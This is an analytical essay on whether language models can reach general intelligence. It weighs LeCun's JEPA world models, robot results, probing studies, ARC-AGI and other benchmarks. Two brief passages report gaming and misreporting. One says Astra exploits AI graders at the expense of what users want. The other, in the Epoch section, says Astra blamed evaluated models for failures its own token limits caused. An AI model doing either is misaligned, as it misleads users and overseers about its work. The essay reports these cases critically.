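The numbers alone don't support that conclusion. If an LLM and a child receive the same amount of data, the amount can't explain why the child understands objects better. LeCun also has to argue that text has the wrong content. The calculation works better as a reply to people who assume that the internet contains far more data than any child could experience.

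Bytes also measure storage rather than information. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave their 70-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.94, so it could compress text to about 2.8 bits per token (1.94 / ln 2), compared with the 24 bits per token that LeCun counts. At that rate, all the public text would take up only 7 to 10 terabytes.

Visual data is also very repetitive, since a bedroom wall looks much the same from one second to the next. If a good model could compress the child's visual data tenfold, the child and the LLM would still have received similar amounts. If it could compress the data a thousandfold, the LLM would have received 60 to 90 times as much as the child. The comparison therefore depends on how much the visual data can be compressed, which LeCun's calculation leaves out.

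LeCun could reply that learning requires repetition. A stream of random numbers has none, and nobody could learn anything from it. That seems right, but then neither the raw size nor the compressed size measures how much a learner can get out of the data. Four years of security footage of an empty car park would also fill many terabytes, but it would teach an AI very little.

LeCun's own method also discards much of the visual data. AMI Labs describes its models as "ignoring unpredictable details", so most of the 115 terabytes may not matter even in his view.

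Robot training gives a rough check on how much a model can learn from hours of video. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model trained at Meta on 15,022 hours of robot video, nearly as many hours as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. The model also had an image encoder that had already learned from other video. The largest version succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts to grasp an object and half of its attempts to lift one, which is far worse than a four-year-old. The videos were much less varied than a childhood, and the model couldn't choose what to look at or touch. Still, the result suggests that children have some other advantage, such as learning more from each hour or running their own experiments.

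The calculation also concerns text alone, and most LLMs now take images too. LeCun's objection to those models is about how they learn.

### How a JEPA works

LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as an image. A JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next, while an LLM predicts the next token and a video generator predicts the next images.

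Zholus and colleagues' model works in three steps. An encoder, *f*, turns the current camera image, *x*, into an embedding, *z*:

zₜ = f(xₜ)

A second network, the predictor *g*, takes the embeddings so far and the robot's actions, *a*, and predicts the next embedding:

ẑₜ₊₁ = g(z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

(The full version also uses the position of the robot's arm as an input.) Training adjusts the predictor to reduce the difference between ẑₜ₊₁ and the embedding of the next image the camera records. The predictor can then predict several steps ahead by using its own predictions as inputs.

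To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the finished task, then searches for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that encoding. Suppose an encoder described a scene with only two numbers, a cup's position along a table and its height. The cup is at (2, 0) and the goal is (8, 0).

| Plan | Predicted encoding | Distance from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the gripper and wait | (2, 0) | 6 |
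| Push the cup part of the way | (6, 0) | 2 |
| Carry the cup and hold it just above the goal | (8, 1) | 1 |

The robot would choose the third plan, carry out the first movement, take a new picture and plan again. Real encodings contain many thousands of numbers that people can't easily interpret. The search starts with random sequences of actions, keeps the best ones and tries variations on them.

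The case for predicting encodings is clearest when some of the future is unpredictable. In a video of a car driving past a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf. If it is trained to minimize average error, it will blur the leaves, because a blur keeps the error low wherever they move. A JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves and keep the car's position and speed.

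LLMs don't have this problem because they choose from a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability. Nobody could list every possible next frame of a video. Many modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one plausible future in full detail, so predicting pixels can work. But they use a lot of computation on details, such as leaves, that a driver would ignore.

Ignoring detail is risky too. An encoder that leaves out small print because it rarely affects how objects move would be bad at checking the expiry date on a medicine bottle. An encoder trained only to make prediction easy could also give every image the same encoding, a failure called collapse, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Zholus and colleagues avoid collapse by keeping their encoder fixed while they train the predictor.

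### What have JEPA robots achieved?

Zholus and colleagues tested their models on a real robot arm, giving them one picture of the finished task as the goal. They also tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
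| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show which approach is better. A picture contains information that an instruction leaves out, and the models were trained differently. The VLAs were better at the hardest task and much worse at the easier ones, perhaps because words such as "lift" are rare in their training data. A person who can pick up a block and put it in a bowl can also lift it, so the VLAs' scores of 0% and 12% suggest that they had learned particular tasks more than a general understanding of objects.

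Zholus and colleagues also found that JEPAs scale predictably, as LLMs do. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models well. As training computation increased, models learned skills in a sensible order: first moving the arm, then moving while holding an object, then getting around an obstacle, and finally, at about 10²² operations, pushing an object towards a target.

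The largest training run took 9.5 × 10²² operations, less than 0.5% of what Sevilla and colleagues estimate for GPT-4. Training could use far more compute, but the fitted curve suggests that the models are already close to the best performance possible with their current data and training method.

Smaller projects have reported higher success rates in easier conditions. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) tested a model called S-JEPA on a real arm, with 20 attempts at each of five short tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. The model succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts when given a picture of the goal and 94 when given a typed instruction. When an operator typed four instructions in a row, the arm completed all four 11 times out of 15. But the researchers had trained the model on 200 recordings from the same arm, whereas RoboJEPA had no training on its specific test tasks.

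JEPA models' success rates drop sharply when conditions change. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes a compact robot model that succeeded 95.2% of the time in tidy scenes on the RoboTwin benchmark and 56.5% of the time when the testers randomised the scenes. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 96.5% on four small control tasks but 73.8% on a test in which conditions shift. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) had already described current JEPA models as brittle. LeCun's main complaint about LLMs is that they can't cope with an unpredictable world, so these drops matter more for his argument than the high scores.

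### Why a good predictor isn't enough

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) studied how far ahead such models can plan. At points in an expert's demonstration, they checked how highly the model ranked the expert's next actions against 100 random alternatives. When the model predicted five steps ahead, its rankings were reliable only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks take an expert 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did no better.

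They then replaced the model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome perfectly. The planner, still looking five steps ahead, succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% of the time when it was 20 steps away. With the learned model, it had succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps, so better prediction would have made almost no difference at that distance.

Much of the trouble comes from choosing whichever plan ends closest to the goal. To put a cup in a closed cupboard, a robot first has to open the door, which may bring the cup no closer to the shelf. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead scores opening the door as little progress. Planning all the way to the goal raised success on distant goals from 30% to 47%, but took more computation. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

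Planners can also use a better measure of progress. S-JEPA replaces the simple distance with a learned score, and completed 85 tasks, compared with 60 for a baseline that used distance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm tests, compared with 35.2% for Meta's V-JEPA 2.1. On object-placement tasks, Slot-JEPA succeeded 76.7% of the time, while V-JEPA 2.1 never succeeded.

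These findings make combining a JEPA with an LLM look attractive. LLMs are good at writing lists of steps, such as "open the cupboard, then pick up the cup, then put it on the shelf", and a JEPA could then plan each short step. S-JEPA's human operator already did something similar by typing one instruction at a time.

### What have AMI Labs and its rivals shown?

AMI Labs aims to build systems that understand the real world, remember, plan and stay under human control, for uses such as factories, robots and healthcare. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, less than three months after it started, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia and Samsung.

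AMI has shown little of this publicly. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". AMI and its partners had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but AMI wasn't discussing products. The most extensive real-robot results above come from Meta, LeCun's former employer.

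*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say a small model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If so, size can't make up for the wrong training. But the small model may still not be able to do the LLM's tasks.

Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, has taken the approach that AMI rejects. Its model Atlas, trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together, generates images and video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video that follows a chosen camera path, and rebuild a real place in 3D from a few photographs. World Labs announced in September that it was joining the chip company AMD. In November it released Atlas to developers, and its *Research & Insights* announced a version that people can explore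 in real time.

Atlas counts against AMI's statement that generative approaches don't work well on sensor data, at least where the aim is a convincing picture. It's less clear how useful such a model is for choosing actions. A video can look right even if the model has a cup's weight wrong, but that error would affect a robot trying to lift the cup. World Labs offers Atlas for building simulations in which robots can practise, and success rates for robots trained that way would be much better evidence of that usefulness than the videos.

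### Do LLMs already contain world models?

LeCun's critics say that an LLM can learn about the world the text describes because this helps it predict the text. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then tried to work out the positions of the pieces from its hidden states. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, reports that a weighted sum of the numbers in those states identified the contents of the squares with over 99% accuracy.

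Pieces in Othello change colour many times during a game, so the model couldn't simply look up the last move on each square to work out the board. In the original study, Li and colleagues also altered the hidden states to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the model was using its internal board.

Other researchers repeated the finding with chess. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2, an ordinary LLM, represents where places are and when events happened in a similarly simple form. But knowing that Lagos is south of Paris is different from predicting what happens if you pull the bottom book out of a pile. The game experiments come closer to a world model in LeCun's sense because the model tracks how each move changes the board, though Othello has exact rules and only 64 squares.

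Internal models can also have errors that go unnoticed because the system predicts well. In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave good directions, but the map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. It did much worse when the researchers added detours, which a person with an accurate map could have routed around.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that LLMs have some internal structure but call it fragile, because nothing in their training forces it to be consistent. They invented a game called FLUX, described its rules in ordinary language, and turned those rules into a simulator. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while LLMs working only from the text won 11%. The LLMs made illegal moves and lost track of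 the game.

This comparison is very uneven because the agents practised in the game and could see its exact state, while the LLMs could do neither. The result shows that keeping an explicit record of the state helps, but an LLM system with programming tools could also keep one, or write a simulator from the rules and test its moves there. Alaswad and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence about LLMs without tools than about the systems people use.

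### Is an LLM a kind of world model?

Dubois also argues formally that LLMs are a special case of world models rather than an alternative to them. A world model needs a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for which state follows each action. An LLM fits this description if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the rule is to add the token to the text.

The formal argument proves very little, because a typewriter also fits the description, with the page as its state and a keystroke as its action. Dubois concedes that the rule is trivial and that everything interesting lies in how the LLM chooses the token. The overall argument therefore depends mostly on the Othello experiments.

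*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a better reason to think that text can teach an LLM about actions and their effects. Text is full of descriptions of both, so an LLM practices several skills by learning to predict it. Completing "she dropped the glass on the stone floor, and it" requires predicting an effect, and completing "the glass broke because she" requires inferring the action that caused the break. But people seldom write down what everyone knows, such as how a wet glass feels just before it slips.

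Dubois describes methods that fall between an LLM and a JEPA. Developers can train a model on ordinary internet text to predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or its own next hidden state. Predicting several tokens at once improved results on a programming benchmark by 15%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has used the method. If the best replacement for LLMs turns out to be a model trained on text to predict hidden states, LeCun and his critics could both reasonably say they were right.

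Dubois thinks the last step, to a full JEPA, is much harder because it needs records of what a system saw, what it did and what happened next. He estimates there are about a billion such records, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. This shortage is an obstacle for the predictor, but the encoder can learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful.

For digital work, developers can train an LLM directly as a world model. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained one on more than 10 million records of agents using search engines, computer terminals, phones and other software. The model, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), predicts the result of each action, such as the checkout page that appears after an agent taps "Buy Now". Agents that practised in the model's simulations improved more than agents that practised only in real environments, partly because the researchers could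 make the simulations difficult in useful ways. Training an agent to predict outcomes before teaching it to act also improved its results on seven benchmarks.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a theorem by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to handle a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. This supports LeCun's view that general intelligence needs one. But the theorem doesn't imply that developers must build the world model separately or avoid token prediction. If an LLM system became general enough, the theorem implies that it would have learned a world model.

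None of this shows that an LLM can learn the physical world equally well. Qwen's model receives even phone screens as text listing their buttons and menus, and software follows rules that people wrote. An LLM could be excellent at predicting how an online shop's website will respond but still predict poorly what will happen in the shop's warehouse.

### Robots that combine both approaches

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the most direct test of whether language models can handle the physical world. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots. They hope that what the model learned from the internet, such as what a mug is and that people hold it by the handle, will help the robot in a kitchen it hasn't seen.

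So far the evidence is mixed. π₀.₅ scored 53% on picking and placing, about twice RoboJEPA's score, but *La-JEPA* reports beating a rival built on a Qwen language model by 15 percentage points in tidy scenes and 20 in randomised ones. Language training therefore doesn't guarantee better control. It does help people specify what they want, and S-JEPA did better with typed instructions than with pictures.

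Alrasheed and colleagues had a VLA propose eight actions and a world model choose the one with the best predicted outcome. This raised the VLA's success rate from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks, which is good evidence that the two kinds of model have learned different things, at least at their present size. The result fits better with the view that LLMs need additions than with the view that something else must replace them.

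### Must AGI have physical skill?

Under the definition used here, AGI matches people across cognitive work, so it doesn't need to do physical work. A person paralysed from the neck down can have general intelligence, and an AI without a body shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do every human job would disagree, and would consider the question settled by the limits of today's robots.

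But robots also fail for cognitive reasons. If a person can fold a shirt by operating a robot remotely, the robot's motors and sensors are good enough, and its failure to fold the shirt alone comes from its software. People operating robots remotely recorded some of the data that Zholus and colleagues used. Rearranging the objects on a table also doesn't change a robot's strength, so La-JEPA's drop from 95% to 57% reflects a weakness in perception or planning, which are both cognitive.

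This makes robotics a useful test of generality, but it tests robot models, which are much smaller than the best LLMs, train on far less data and have to act quickly. A poor result for an 8-billion-parameter robot model is weak evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra understands how objects behave. A better test would give a leading LLM system time to plan, let it watch through a camera, and measure how well it could direct a capable robot or a human helper through an unfamiliar repair.

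### Does abstract thought need physical experience?

In 2026, AI systems without bodies disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about shapes in too many dimensions for anyone to picture. That result and the year's other proofs are very hard to reconcile with the strongest form of LeCun's view, which would be that an AI can't think well about anything until it has experienced the physical world.

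LeCun's explanation that mathematics consists of predictable sequences seems weak, because nobody could have predicted those proofs in any ordinary sense. Mathematics differs from many physical tasks because computers can easily check its answers.

Human cases also suggest that abstract thought doesn't need any one kind of experience. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox when he was about one, and in 1711 he became Cambridge's Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, Isaac Newton's former post. He received almost none of LeCun's 115 terabytes of visual data. But he could still walk, touch and handle objects, so his case is evidence about vision, not about physical experience in general. There is no human case of growing up without a body, and the text LLMs learn from was written by people who had bodies.

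Physical experience might still matter for some kinds of new ideas. Zahavy thinks Einstein's discovery of relativity depended on imagining physical situations, and proposes letting AI run simulations to develop similar intuitions. An LLM system can already write and run a physics simulation, though it has to know what to simulate. A simulation includes only the physics programmed into it, so it might help more with noticing the consequences of known laws than with finding new ones.

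Much desk work also depends on understanding physical space. An architect has to notice that a door will hit a radiator, and an engineer has to judge whether a mechanic can reach a bolt. AGI would have to do both. Most of the mistakes that leading models still make on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that are easy for people, come from misreading images. LeCun's objection therefore applies even to an AI that works only on a computer. If training LLMs on more images, video and simulated practice removes these errors, he will have been right that text is not enough but wrong that LLMs are a dead end.

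## How reliable are language models on unfamiliar and open-ended work?

LLM systems' abilities are much more uneven than people's. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But two early testers panned it on the day it came out, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用*, 2026). One of them, the developer Theo Browne, called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, though he said it caught problems in code that other models missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says it can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

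Researchers often describe a system with uneven abilities as "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI fairly narrowly as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. He says the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or hallucinations.

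### Why are LLMs better at proofs than at research plans?

Much of the unevenness probably comes from RL, which works best when a grader can quickly tell good attempts from bad ones. A proof checker that takes one second per proof can grade 10,000 proofs in less than three hours. An expert who takes half an hour per research plan would need 5,000 hours to grade 10,000 plans, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Experts may also disagree about which plans are good.

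Developers can cheaply use another AI model as the grader instead, but the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

This explanation implies that LLMs should do well on unfamiliar problems with definite answers, and they do. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, with tools for searching the literature and running code, got 98% of the answers right for an average of less than $3 per problem. Games also have a clear measure of success. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning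 over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

### ARC-AGI and learning new skills

Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test his idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so schooling should give little advantage. The rule changes from task to task, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

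The second version has the same format but harder rules, often several at once. The third consists of small games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win.

| Version | Earlier AI result | Later AI result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 76% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 38% (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) | At or near 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
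| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

People can solve all three versions. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and at least two members of the public solved each task in the second. Sceptics therefore cited AI's low early scores on each version as evidence that LLMs couldn't reason about anything new.

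They were partly right about the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Four years of larger pretraining runs, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised the score only from 0% to 5%. The score jumped when OpenAI used RL to train models to reason at length. But AI then improved much faster on the later versions. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to the magazine R&D World. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found that models often noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, and that they mistook the puzzles for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Months later, ARC Prize still described the games as easy for humans but hard for AI.

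Astra's score depended heavily on its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. With the harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level. With the standard harness, which carries over only the notes that a model selects, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Preserving earlier reasoning therefore mattered more than increasing reasoning effort, which again suggests that memory is a bottleneck.

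ARC Prize also measured how quickly Astra learned. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and it compared the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median for the people who completed that level. Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in learning speed even after AI could finish the games. This is strong evidence against the claim that LLM systems can't pick up a new skill from little experience. The imaginary system Clerk, which needed thousands of rounds to learn a card game, now seems worse at this than real systems.

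But counting actions leaves out the experience a player brings to the game. A model that has practised on thousands of artificial puzzle games would start with far more relevant experience than most people, and Chollet's idea of efficiency is meant to account for that. Astra's 99.9% run also cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. Cost matters less to the long-term question, since AI prices usually fall quickly.

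ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" but doesn't regard it as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test whether an LLM system can learn something new when success is easy to recognise, not whether it can decide what is worth doing.

### Humanity's First Exam

LLMs still make simple errors, though the best ones make few. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

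Kelly and colleagues at Google kept a question only if at least one model in a panel from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wrote variants of each question, with small changes to the names, layout or details. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. After removing ambiguous questions, they had 544 questions in 136 families of four similar questions.

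Kelly and colleagues then asked 18 models each question six times. They calculated each model's accuracy and the chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

| Model | Accuracy on one attempt | All 16 attempts correct | All 16 correct, vision only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
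| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The first five models have the highest scores for consistency, and they average 86% on it.

This measure of consistency is very strict. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family right, and the one wrong answer is among its six attempts at one question. There are 15 ways to choose four of those six attempts, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer. The model therefore scores 5/15, or 33%, for that family, even though its accuracy is 96%.

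GPT-6.2 Astra tends to fail the same few questions every time. It got 16 answers in a row to the same question right 92.4% of the time, whereas a model with its 97.8% accuracy would do so only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶) if its errors were random. This pattern makes its errors easier to predict, but asking again won't fix them. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

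These results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. People got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right, a lower accuracy than every model in the table. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people repeated attempts or the variants. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 attempts and made errors independently, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time.

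The exam is better evidence that different things are difficult for people and LLMs. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. An AI that can check a proof may therefore still miscount the boxes in a photograph.

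### Are the easy mistakes mostly visual?

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Another 8% of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a problem, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an important detail changed. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model classify the errors, and a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

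Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% at low reasoning effort to 98% at high effort, but on vision questions it rose only from 67% to 70%. If the network fails to detect an object when it processes an image, reasoning about the image in words probably won't recover it.

A shortage of reward does not explain these mistakes well, because the number of mugs in a picture is as easy to check as the answer to a sum, and developers can generate millions of pictures with known answers. Developers may have trained models less on such pictures, or the models' networks may encode images too coarsely. Either problem would be fairly ordinary to fix, and models are improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% for consistency on the vision questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored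 62%.

Other visual benchmarks show that LLMs can clearly see, but have gaps that people wouldn't expect. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failed attempts at questions about images. It attributed 53% to errors in perception, 41% to errors in inferring something the image didn't directly show, and only 5% to errors in abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed a Chinese model at perceiving colour. Leading models did better than people on *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement. On questions about which objects were near something, GPT-6 Astra was right 86% of the time and people 71%, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

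### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most paid work is harder to grade than a picture puzzle. Epoch AI's staff test models on tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. They grade the results by the standards they use for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

In November 2026, Hong found that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, graders found that models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. The models also rated their own output above better work by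 people, so having them check their own work might not help much.

Two examples from an earlier round, in October, illustrate these complaints. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than a mistake in its own set-up. In the other, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while a human designer made a simple one.

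GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% in that round. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model improved a lot on Epoch AI's work while OpenAI's didn't improve. Yet OpenAI's newer model beat its predecessor on both ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's First Exam. Gains on tests with definite answers therefore don't reliably carry over to open-ended work, though Fable's improvement is good evidence that LLMs can get better at it.

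A score of 65% can overstate how close AI is to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, they can suggest promising research directions but have more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. All of the outputs would have needed revision or a rewrite. Even a result that is 80% right saves no time if finding and fixing the mistakes takes as long as doing the task.

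The test is also small, with 11 tasks from one organisation in the October round, and demanding enough that a good new employee might not meet every criterion on a first attempt. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the finding that no model passed any task is partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

Success rates are also low on wider tests of paid work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index, which includes projects in architecture, animation and data analysis, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3% of a set of 91 tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed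 details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a busy reviewer would overlook those omissions more easily.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, so present failures don't show that open-ended work is beyond LLMs. Still, their performance on such work has lagged well behind their performance in mathematics, most plausibly because good graders are scarce.

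### Can LLMs judge research proposals?

If LLMs could judge open-ended work as well as experts, developers could use them as graders, which would mostly solve the shortage of reward signals for training on such work. Researchers have therefore started to test LLMs' judgement directly.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferable. They estimate that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

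With so few pairs, 60% is only modest evidence that the model has any skill, because random guessing would score that high about one time in 25. The benchmark also measures only agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The *IdeaTaste* benchmark (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models with the papers that people published in 2026. The models had read the literature up to 2025 in four fields. They identified the topics and general methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the concrete approaches.

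A model with a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly on this measure, so experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and the proposals that didn't resemble any human paper did worst. The models' unusual ideas don't seem to have been overlooked opportunities, at least in the experts' opinion.

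A judge that is right 60% of the time would make a poor grader for RL. A developer would need a majority vote of about 65 such judges to get the right answer 95% of the time, compared with about seven judges that are each right 77% of the time. These figures assume that the judges make independent mistakes, but copies of the same model would share many of their mistakes, and training would teach the model being graded to exploit them.

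*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a more promising result. It tests whether a model can choose the better direction partway through a long task, where records of past attempts show which choice worked out. Advice from a model trained on such choices raised another agent's success rate on unseen tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. Judgement therefore seems trainable when someone has recorded the outcomes. The outcomes of research programmes, however, can take years to emerge and are hard to attribute to a single choice.

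### Would symbolic methods fix this?

Marcus and Chollet think neural networks need help from symbolic methods. Marcus has long argued for hybrid systems in which a network handles perception and language while a symbolic part stores explicit facts and applies rules to them. A rule for addition, for example, works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the system has never seen, whereas a network that has only learned from examples may get unusual cases wrong.

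Chollet favours program search guided by a neural network. To solve a grid puzzle, a computer looks for a short program that turns the first grid of every example pair into the second. Suppose a program has six steps and each step can be any of 50 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "recolour". There are then 50⁶, or about 16 billion, possible programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to the three most plausible operations, only 3⁶, or 729, remain. The computer can run all of them and discard any that get an example wrong.

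LLMs turned out to be good at proposing candidate solutions. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that fit the puzzle's examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, far more than GPT-4o could solve by answering directly. Some of the best entries on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 also used an LLM, repeatedly refining its answers.

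An LLM that writes code and uses a proof checker is a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods in the broad sense. Lean, which checked the year's most famous AI proofs, is purely symbolic, so Marcus can fairly count those results as support for combining the two approaches. But a network trained at very large scale searched for the proofs, without hand-written mathematical intuitions. Using a checker like Lean is also consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, because the checker becomes more useful as computing power grows.

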